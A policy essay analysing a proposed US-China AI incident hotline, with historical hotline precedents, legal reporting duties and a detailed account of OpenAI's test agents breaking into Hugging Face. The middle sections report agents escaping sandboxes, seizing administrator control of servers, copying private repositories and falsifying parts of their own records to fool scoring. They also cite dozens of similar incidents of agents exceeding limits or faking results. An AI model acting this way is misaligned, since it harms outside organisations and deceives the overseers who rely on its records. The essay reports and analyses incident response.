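The main difference is the name of the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to adopt it. The name hardly matters while both governments mean the same thing, but it could matter in the rules for using the channel. An official who took "super intelligence" literally might not use the channel for an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers.

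Neither text defines which incidents trigger a notification. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November of serious incidents, while the joint commitment covers incidents without qualification. A runaway agent that copied customer files from a Chinese cloud company would count under the September agreement as written, might count as serious, and probably would not count as a threat to national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also finds it unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other.

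The channel's operator is also unknown. Bessent negotiated the agreement, but Asia Society notes that the Treasury Department has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it has no regulatory power. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Elmgren and Koh's proposal to pair diplomats with CAISI and the CAC would settle who operates the channel, but neither government has publicly adopted it.

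Neither text promises a reply or sets a deadline for one. Sun, speaking to The Straits Times in September, wanted designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency communication procedures. Those procedures would be the place for a deadline for acknowledging messages, which would be the easiest of the missing details to agree on because neither side would have to admit anything.

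Neither government's description of the channel mentions companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore quoted in The Straits Times, doubted that the channel would do much to reduce competition, since companies on both sides "will be pressing for an advantage". He considered it an achievable way to build confidence but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Asia Society points out that AI, unlike earlier technologies of comparable importance, has been developed and deployed by private firms. Governments could learn about nuclear accidents from their own staff, but they will learn about many AI incidents only if a company tells them.

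The US government could build on CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. The people involved already know one another, though an evaluator's office phone isn't staffed around the clock like a duty desk.

### The record of the older lines

China and the United States agreed in 1998 to set up a direct telephone link between their presidents. It was severely tested on 7 May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing an accident. According to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but the two did not speak until 14 May.

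On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. Ambassador Joseph Prueher first met a senior Foreign Ministry official about twelve hours after the collision. China held the crew for eleven days.

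These two cases are slightly misleading as proof that China ignores hotlines, though people often cite them that way. The 2001 calls went mostly through embassy and military contacts rather than the presidential link, and the equipment did not fail in either case. Jiang chose not to talk for a week, and in 2001 the officials the Americans were calling may not have been allowed to say anything until their leaders had settled on a position.

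The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up the Defense Telephone Link, the military line that Elmgren and Koh criticise for needing 48 hours' notice. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, said that Beijing had declined. China's defence ministry confirmed two days later that it had refused the call, saying that American conduct had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

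Some calls have worked. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American military officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley assured him that no attack was coming. Successful calls usually stay secret, so the public record probably makes the lines look less effective than they are. Unlike Milley, however, the developer of a runaway agent would not have time to arrange a call.

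The closest precedent for an AI line is the cyber hotline that Presidents Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015, exactly eleven years before the White House announced the AI channel. The hotline was part of a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. If one country asked for help with malicious activity coming from the other's territory and the request ran into difficulty, officials could use the hotline to escalate it. The announcement also named the participants. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would lead for the United States, and the Chinese side would include the public security ministry and the internet regulator now known as the CAC. The two governments have published considerably less detail about AI.

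The cyber hotline began operating in August 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the ministerial dialogue with another, which met in October 2017, and the two governments promised there to keep using the hotline. The new dialogue does not appear to have met again. There is hardly any public record of the hotline after that meeting, though nobody seems to have announced its end. A line that depends on a regular meeting can evidently fall out of use when the meetings stop, even if the original agreement was fairly specific.

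Military talks have been more durable, though politics has interrupted them. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended the maritime safety talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. It resumed them in 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the latest round ended the day after the Shenzhen meeting. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists this agreement and the AI channel among the results of the September summit.

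### Three routes for one warning

Suppose an American developer finds that its agent has entered a Chinese cloud company's servers and cannot stop it from outside. The developer could send a warning through both governments, send it directly to the Chinese company and copy both governments, or warn the company first and the governments later.

Under Elmgren and Koh's design, each of the five handovers on the official route can go wrong in its own way.

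| Handover | What can delay it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CAISI | Engineers want to confirm the fault, and lawyers want to read the text | The developer plays down its own mistake |
| CAISI to the State Department | Other agencies ask to see the message and check it for secrets | An official removes details that the Chinese engineers need |
| State Department to the Foreign Ministry | Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead, and a political dispute may leave the call unanswered | A translator makes a mistake, or diplomats read the warning as an accusation |
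| Foreign Ministry to the CAC | Senior officials want to approve the response | Officials add their own view of American motives |
| CAC to the cloud company | The CAC has to find the engineer on duty | The company fears punishment and treats the warning as an inspection |

The reply has to come back the same way. If the Chinese engineers ask which access key the agent is using, the question and answer together take ten more handovers. At a fairly optimistic half-hour each, the engineers would wait five hours for information the developer could read out in seconds.

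In a copied call, the developer sends the warning to the Chinese company's duty desk and to CAISI at the same time, and the Chinese company forwards it to the CAC. The warning reaches the people who can act after only one handover. The only government each company contacts is its own, so an American developer doesn't have to correspond with a Chinese regulator. Lawyers can still delay the message, because a copy to the authorities is close to a formal report, and the Chinese company may need official permission before it sends technical details back. Engineers may also write more cautiously if they know officials are reading. If the two teams switch to a phone call, the governments' information will soon be out of date unless someone keeps sending them notes.

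A company-first call also starts with a single handover, and the main delay would be convincing a stranger in another country that the caller is genuine. The other handovers come later, when each company tells its own government and the governments talk to each other. By then the companies may have agreed on an account that makes them both look better. One government could also hear about the incident before the other. If the Chinese company informs the CAC promptly and the American developer waits until morning, China's Foreign Ministry may ask American officials about an intrusion they have not heard about, and their honest "we don't know" would sound like evasion.

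The copied call looks like the best default. Copying a prepared form takes no time, so calling the company first has little advantage beyond avoiding official attention. But a copied call needs addresses at CAISI and the CAC that someone monitors at night, and neither government has announced one. The official route is still needed when the warning contains information that a company may not send abroad, or when the Chinese company has no duty desk. It is also the only one of the three routes that could begin without any Chinese company agreeing to take part.

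### What American law requires

An American developer's duty to inform the authorities comes mainly from state law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

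- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

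New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws face federal opposition, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

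These deadlines would do little for the government channel, because fifteen days, or even three, is far too long for a runaway agent. The reports also go to Sacramento and eventually New York, whereas the channel starts in Washington. California may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. California's definition would also probably not cover an agent that copied files from a Chinese server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer.

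The US government has relied on voluntary cooperation. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but Asia Society stresses that companies can decline. The United States therefore lacks the national reporting system that Triolo regards as a precondition for the channel. China has its own, shorter reporting deadlines.

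Neither state law requires a developer to warn a foreign company, and calling one does not by itself create a duty to report. But the call can establish when the reporting deadline starts. A developer that warned a Chinese company on Monday would have trouble convincing California that it discovered the incident on Thursday. This does not hurt a company that intends to report on time, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer that nobody call until the facts are clearer.

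### When companies and governments give different accounts

Diplomats have good reason to worry about direct calls. Suppose an American engineer tells a Chinese company at 2 a.m. that the intruder is a test agent and the intrusion was an accident. At 4 a.m., the State Department tells the Foreign Ministry that it is still investigating and cannot rule anything out. Both statements may be honest, but Beijing now has two American accounts and has to guess which to believe. If the engineer was wrong because a criminal had taken over the agent, the correction will look like a change of story.

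The engineer's call could also pre-empt a decision that belongs to the US government, which might want to inform Beijing at a higher level or warn other countries at the same time. Chinese officials who assume that a large American developer works closely with its government might mistake the call for an official message.

In the first hours, officials have few facts of their own to offer. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people with authority are often not the people who know how to evaluate models. An official message about a runaway agent would therefore either repeat what the developer had told CAISI or contain very little. Delaying the engineers' call until officials had something to say would mostly give the agent more time.

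The embassy bombing partly supports both sides of this argument. In June 1999 Washington sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing to explain in detail how the targeting error had happened, including the use of outdated maps. The Chinese government was not convinced. The explanation came almost six weeks after the bombing, from the government under suspicion, and Chinese experts had no independent way to check it. With a runaway agent, the Chinese company could compare the developer's account with its own logs within minutes. But the bombing shows that technical detail may not persuade a government that suspects intent, so an engineer's evidence cannot replace a political assurance.

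Sun said that contact points and agreed procedures would help clarify "facts and intentions" early in a crisis. Engineers could send the technical facts, and governments could deal with intentions. The engineers would not speak for their government, and they would send any correction to everyone who had received the original message. The tasks overlap in a statement such as "this is our agent," which is both a technical fact and an admission with diplomatic consequences. The developer would still have to say it, because the Chinese engineers would need to know whom to ask for help.

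## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A developer can't tell others that an agent is its own until it knows, and in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to find out. Its agents left Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and no border or diplomatic dispute separated their security teams. The delay therefore had other causes, which an emergency contact between American and Chinese companies would also have to address.

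### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. For these tests, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Some exercises had no solution, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

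METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The roughly 700 that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the record of who knew what inside the company comes mostly from OpenAI.

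OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes three warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Around the same time, agents in an unrelated experiment used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

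OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. A warning from a foreign company could also have failed to reach them. But OpenAI warned an outsider quickly when it knew whom to tell. On 6 July, a day after opening its investigation, it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw that the agents had exploited.

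### Two investigations of the same break-in

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and stayed until 13 July, according to the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters' reporting. The agents ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control over part of the infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the exercises, according to an account that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

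Neither company seems to have understood what was happening that weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The company also promises in it that serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerting had been weak. The attack had begun to slow before anyone at OpenAI intervened, because many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR could not establish why those runs ended.

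In its disclosure, Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unknown model. The company had stopped the intrusion, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk, but the later technical report is probably more reliable.

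Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network. A security alert on 19 July led responders to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with an intruder. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

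Reuters reported that the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. The accounts are compatible if Reuters meant communication about OpenAI's role, since on 17 July OpenAI was only asking about its own data.

### Where a call was possible

| Date | What the companies knew | Did one call the other? |
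|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission | No call on record |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own servers | No, but OpenAI warned JFrog |
| 11–12 July | Neither company understood that an attack was under way | No |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose | No call on record |
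| 17 July | OpenAI had heard of the break-in but not of its own part in it | Yes, OpenAI asked about its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI knew that agents were attacking its research network | Not until the next day |
| 20 July | OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials | Yes, and the companies linked the two cases |

The conversation on 17 July is the most instructive because the companies were already in touch. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim of the attack, but it would have been more useful to ask whether it was the source. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name of the OpenAI server in its records, or whether anyone there had recognised it by 17 July. If someone had, and if the two security response teams had routinely compared identifying details, they could have linked the cases three days earlier.

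Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish its investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the providers. If OpenAI was one of them, its filters blocked a record of what its own agents had done. A person at a duty desk could have read that record and arranged access to a model without the filters.

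Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Beijing-based Z.ai, on its own machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports around 17,600 logged events. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An American company thus relied on a Chinese product in the emergency but didn't need to contact Z.ai, because it could download the weights.

Linking the cases on 17 July would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. It would not have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended four days earlier. But OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, and an earlier answer from Hugging Face could have led OpenAI to stop the tests before then.

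### If the victim had been Chinese

If the agents had instead attacked a Chinese model-hosting platform, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and the platform and OpenAI had each other's emergency contact, it would probably have made no difference until 10 July. OpenAI could in principle have traced the unauthorised internet use in May to accounts on the platform and warned it. But OpenAI reports no such warning to Hugging Face, whose staff were easier to reach. In early July OpenAI knew only that its agents had seized one of its own servers, so it knew of no outside victim to warn.

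OpenAI could not have called anyone during the attack, because it did not know its agents were involved. Hugging Face had the best chance of making an early call. Once it realised that AI agents were in its servers, it could have asked every frontier developer on its contact list whether they recognised the server names, network addresses and accounts in its logs. OpenAI could have quickly identified its own server. If Hugging Face had asked on Monday 13 July, OpenAI might have learned that day, rather than on 20 July, that its agents were involved.

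This could have saved up to a week, but only if both companies had acted well. The platform would have had to tell several foreign competitors about a break-in before it knew how serious it was. It could have reduced the embarrassment by sending identifying details without describing the damage. The person at OpenAI who received the enquiry would have needed the judgment and authority to stop a test. On 27 June, the on-call staff already had evidence that agents were misbehaving but let the run continue.

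Hugging Face published its disclosure publicly in English on 16 July, whereas a Chinese platform might have told only its own authorities. OpenAI would then have had no reason to ask about its data on 17 July, and it probably wouldn't have been a customer of the platform anyway. Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. OpenAI credits an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, but two of Reuters' sources said that the company realised its responsibility only after Hugging Face's post. If they are right, OpenAI might have remained unaware for longer without a public disclosure.

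If the attacked platform had been Chinese, OpenAI would have most needed a contact there on 20 July, when it found the stolen credentials. Without one, it would have had to write to a general address for reporting security flaws or go through both governments. It would also have needed a reply, because it became much more confident that the cases were connected when Hugging Face told it about the replaced credentials and the server name. If the Chinese platform had accepted the warning and said nothing in return, OpenAI would only have suspected a connection.

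OpenAI could have sent its agents' instructions and logs to show that the attack was an accident. But METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records because they believed the scoring system would check them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had managed to falsify small parts of the record. A Chinese engineer who compared such a transcript with the platform's logs might have found a mismatch and blamed OpenAI for it. OpenAI would have done better to disclose the falsification along with the records.

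Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, quickly accepted that the attack was an accident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him on 21 July as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A Chinese executive with no business relationship with OpenAI would have had less reason to say so publicly, and officials in Beijing might not have agreed.

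### If the agents had been Chinese

Schneier wrote that if the attack had involved a Chinese model from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis". He gave no argument for this, but the sequence of events makes it plausible. If Hugging Face had found a Chinese developer's server name in its logs on 13 July, it would have reported the break-in to law enforcement, as it did. American investigators could then have spent a week with their main clue pointing to China, while the developer did not know that its agents were responsible.

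A company contact could have been hard to use that week. Hugging Face would probably have consulted the FBI before calling a Chinese company it suspected of the attack, and the FBI might have preferred not to alert a suspect. Agreeing in advance that victims may immediately send a short technical enquiry would make such a call easier. The call could still conflict with a criminal investigation, and some victims would still choose to wait.

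If Hugging Face had called anyway on 17 July, the Chinese developer, knowing no more than OpenAI did that day, might honestly have said that the agents were not its own. On 20 July it would have had to withdraw the denial. Between two friendly American companies this would have been embarrassing, but many people in Washington would have concluded that the Chinese company had lied. The duty desk should therefore say which records it has searched and that it has found no match so far, and send a correction if that changes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about the public accounts of the attack, which changed after publication. It accepts dated corrections but considers it a failure to change a claim silently.

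Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attackers might have used an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. If investigators had recognised a Chinese open-weight model early on, they would have learned very little about who was running it, since anyone can download and run one. A call to its developer could at least have prompted the company to check its own machines.

When the Chinese developer found the stolen credentials on 20 July, it would have been able to email Hugging Face at the security address in the company's disclosure. But a message from a stranger claiming responsibility for a famous hack might have looked like a hoax. With a company contact, Hugging Face could have verified the sender and answered more quickly.

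### Late discovery and late disclosure

OpenAI was slow to discover the attack but disclosed it quickly. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered the link nine days later. It informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next. An internal team had first noticed the unauthorised internet access around 26 May, about 55 days before OpenAI discovered the link. OpenAI's promptness is weak evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, since Hugging Face had already gone public and contacted the FBI.

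Anthropic provides better evidence. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic could probably have kept those two cases quiet for some time, but it told all three organisations.

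Anthropic was also slow to discover its incidents. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April and the start of Anthropic's review to 23 July, after the company had learned of OpenAI's disclosure. The review had found all three incidents by Friday 24 July, at least twelve weeks after the earliest. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July and the public three days later. The published dates do not show whether the weekend delayed the notification to the organisations, but a duty desk that works at weekends would remove that possible cause.

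Hugging Face knew about its intruder before OpenAI did, but the victims in Anthropic's case suspected nothing and so could not have asked anyone for help. A company contact therefore has to let either side alert the other. It also cannot replace public disclosure, because a private call from OpenAI to Hugging Face would have settled the matter between them without prompting Anthropic to search its own records.

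Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, six days after Anthropic had urged other developers to do similar reviews. Google confirmed in September that breaches had taken place in May. The longest precisely dated delay was 84 days. An AI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

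The Google and Medicare dates do not show how long the companies knew before reporting the intrusions. A developer that discovers an intrusion on day 83 and reports it on day 84 has poor monitoring but discloses promptly. If it discovers the intrusion on day 1 and waits until day 84, an emergency contact will help only if the company is willing to use it. In the two cases with a known discovery date, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, far more time passed before discovery than between discovery and disclosure. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the companies themselves supplied both dates.

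More cases will probably follow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Better tracking would help a developer discover sooner that an agent had reached someone else's computers, though most faked test results would not justify a call to another company.

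### What disclosure cost the companies

Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. A company's lawyers would also consider legal liability before allowing a call. Reuters noted that the news came while OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

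OpenAI drew further criticism by releasing more detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report, says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A less candid report might have led to less critical coverage. METR's investigators recognized this problem, writing that harsh treatment could discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. They said this concern influenced their judgment in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

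The incident itself caused most of the disruption to OpenAI's operations. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. It also delayed large training runs and restricted its research network. It would have needed to do much of this even if the public had never found out. OpenAI is also writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties. An emergency contact at another company would depend on rules like these, because an engineer who has a foreign counterpart's number still needs permission to use it.

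Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of possible internet access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes, though the summary is AI-generated. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and apologise to its users, but gained a good reputation for its response. OpenAI praised its speed and gave it access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders.

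These consequences followed public disclosure. A confidential warning to one affected company would normally attract less attention, but the recipient could still publish it. A Chinese company might also have to pass it to officials, who could use it to argue that American developers cannot control their agents. The American companies' accounts of the Hugging Face attack do not indicate how Chinese officials or companies reacted, so it is unclear from them whether Beijing would treat such a warning as help or as an admission of guilt.

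## Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw: what a Chinese company may tell a foreign one

A Chinese developer whose agent had broken into an American company's servers would have to consider its own government before calling that company. The best-known precedent is discouraging. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's computing arm, warned an American organisation about a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A month later a Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly. That complaint does not show that Chinese companies need official permission before warning foreigners.

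### The warning and the suspension

Log4j is software that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. A feature added in 2013 let an attacker take control of a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Analysts at a US government agency later scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

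The fullest account is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents. On 24 November 2021, the engineer emailed the address that Apache publishes for security reports. He described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code, and attached screenshots and a working demonstration. On 9 December, while Apache was still preparing its fix, he wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Apache brought the release forward and published the fix the next day.

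The engineer did roughly what an emergency contact would do. He wrote directly to people who could act, gave them the information they needed, and told them when the situation changed. He needed no prior arrangement because Apache expects strangers to report flaws.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) learned of the flaw from a third party, whose report ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* dates to 9 December. The Chinese government later told the board that Alibaba had called the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the first email to Apache.

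News of the punishment came on 22 December. *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (Reuters, 2021) reported, citing a Chinese business newspaper's account of a ministry notice, that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry would reassess the partnership after six months in light of the company's reforms. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021), in the state-run China Daily, confirmed the six-month period through unnamed sources close to the ministry, who added that the company had not effectively supported the ministry's work on threats and software flaws.

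Alibaba Cloud responded the next day. According to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*, the company said its engineer had followed "industry norms" but that it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time. It promised to improve its compliance. The newspaper, which Alibaba owns, noted that MIIT had issued no public statement about the decision. Being a partner in the platform is official recognition of a company's skill in handling threats, so losing that status could hurt business, though the newspaper found specific losses hard to determine. None of these reports mentions a fine.

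Seven months later, an attaché at the Chinese embassy in Washington read the board a statement on MIIT's behalf that called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider "worthy of recognition". He would not answer follow-up questions, and the board could not verify the reason for the suspension. The praise may have been diplomacy for an American audience, but it is consistent with reports from December 2021, which say the ministry objected that Alibaba told it late and mention no objection to Alibaba telling Apache.

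### The 2021 vulnerability rules

China's rules on software flaws, which apply to companies and individuals, had taken effect on 1 September 2021, less than three months before the engineer's first email. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a summary for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the different duties the rules place on different groups.

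A company that provides hardware or software must report a flaw in its own product to MIIT within two days. It must also help affected users protect themselves and, if the flaw is in a component, tell the component's supplier. If the company refuses to correct a breach of these duties, or the breach has serious consequences, the authorities can fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The rules only encourage people who find a flaw in somebody else's product to inform the provider and the authorities.

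The rules also forbid people who look for flaws from giving undisclosed information about a flaw to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's provider. Apache provides Log4j, so the exception covered the engineer's emails.

It is less clear whether Alibaba Cloud broke the two-day rule. Some of Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, and the board calculated that the company was 17 days late if the flaw counted as one in those products. But in that case the rules would also have required Alibaba to tell Apache, as the supplier of the faulty component. If the flaw counted only as Apache's, Alibaba had no deadline. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, also describes the duties for flaws found outside a company's own systems as "less clear".

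MIIT may not have relied on these rules at all. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), an Atlantic Council study of the rules' effects, cites an anonymous source who thought the ministry had more likely used a clause in Alibaba's contract for the threat-sharing platform. To protect itself, a Chinese company therefore has to know both the published rules and what the ministries it works with expect.

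American critics worry more about what the Chinese government does with the reports. The board feared that the two-day deadline would let Beijing exploit flaws before anyone had fixed them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) goes further and accuses China of turning software flaws into weapons. The board was part of the US government and so hardly neutral, but an American security team would probably share its suspicion.

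### Two calls under the rules

Suppose researchers at ByteDance discover that a certain request makes an OpenAI service reveal other customers' files. If the service counts as a network product, ByteDance may tell OpenAI because OpenAI is the provider, but it is not allowed to tell Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI until the flaw is public. ByteDance would have to inform MIIT only if one of its own products contained the flaw, but after the Log4j case its lawyers would surely want to inform the ministry the same day.

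The rules fit other weaknesses in AI models less well. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is dangerous, but it may not be the kind of flaw the drafters had in mind in 2021. If the rules do not cover it, neither the reporting duty nor the ban applies, and ByteDance would have to guess how officials would see the call.

Suppose that an AI agent run by ByteDance has got into OpenAI's servers. Most of what OpenAI needs to know in the first hour does not involve a product flaw. The difficulty comes when ByteDance wants to explain how the agent got in, because that may mean describing such a flaw.

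| What ByteDance wants to tell OpenAI | Position under the 2021 rules |
|---|---|
| The network addresses and accounts the agent is using | The ban does not apply, because this is not a product flaw |
| The agent's task, and whether the attempt to stop it worked | The ban does not apply |
| An undisclosed flaw in OpenAI's own software | ByteDance may tell OpenAI as the provider |
| An undisclosed flaw in a third company's software | ByteDance may tell that company but not OpenAI |
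| An undisclosed flaw in ByteDance's own software | ByteDance must tell MIIT within two days, and must help OpenAI if OpenAI uses the software; otherwise the position is unclear |

The flaw in a third company's software is the most awkward item, and a realistic one, since OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in JFrog's server software in July 2026. If ByteDance's agent exploited a similar flaw, OpenAI might be running the same software and would urgently want to know. ByteDance could lawfully tell JFrog and ask it to warn OpenAI, but this would bring another company into the emergency. In the meantime, ByteDance could advise OpenAI to disconnect a particular server without saying why, although even that might reveal too much.

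### Reporting within hours

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines much shorter than two days. Most companies have four hours to report an incident to the CAC's provincial office, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. The deadlines apply to incidents in the top three of four levels of severity, which include those that cause direct losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). A company that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts and add the rest later.

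These deadlines could affect calls in both directions. If an American developer warned Alibaba about an agent in Alibaba's cloud, and the damage was serious enough, Alibaba would have to tell the authorities within hours. The American caller should expect Chinese officials to learn that same day what it said. If a Chinese developer's agent had harmed only American servers, the measures might not apply, since they chiefly concern networks in China. But a runaway agent may well damage its developer's own systems too, as OpenAI's did.

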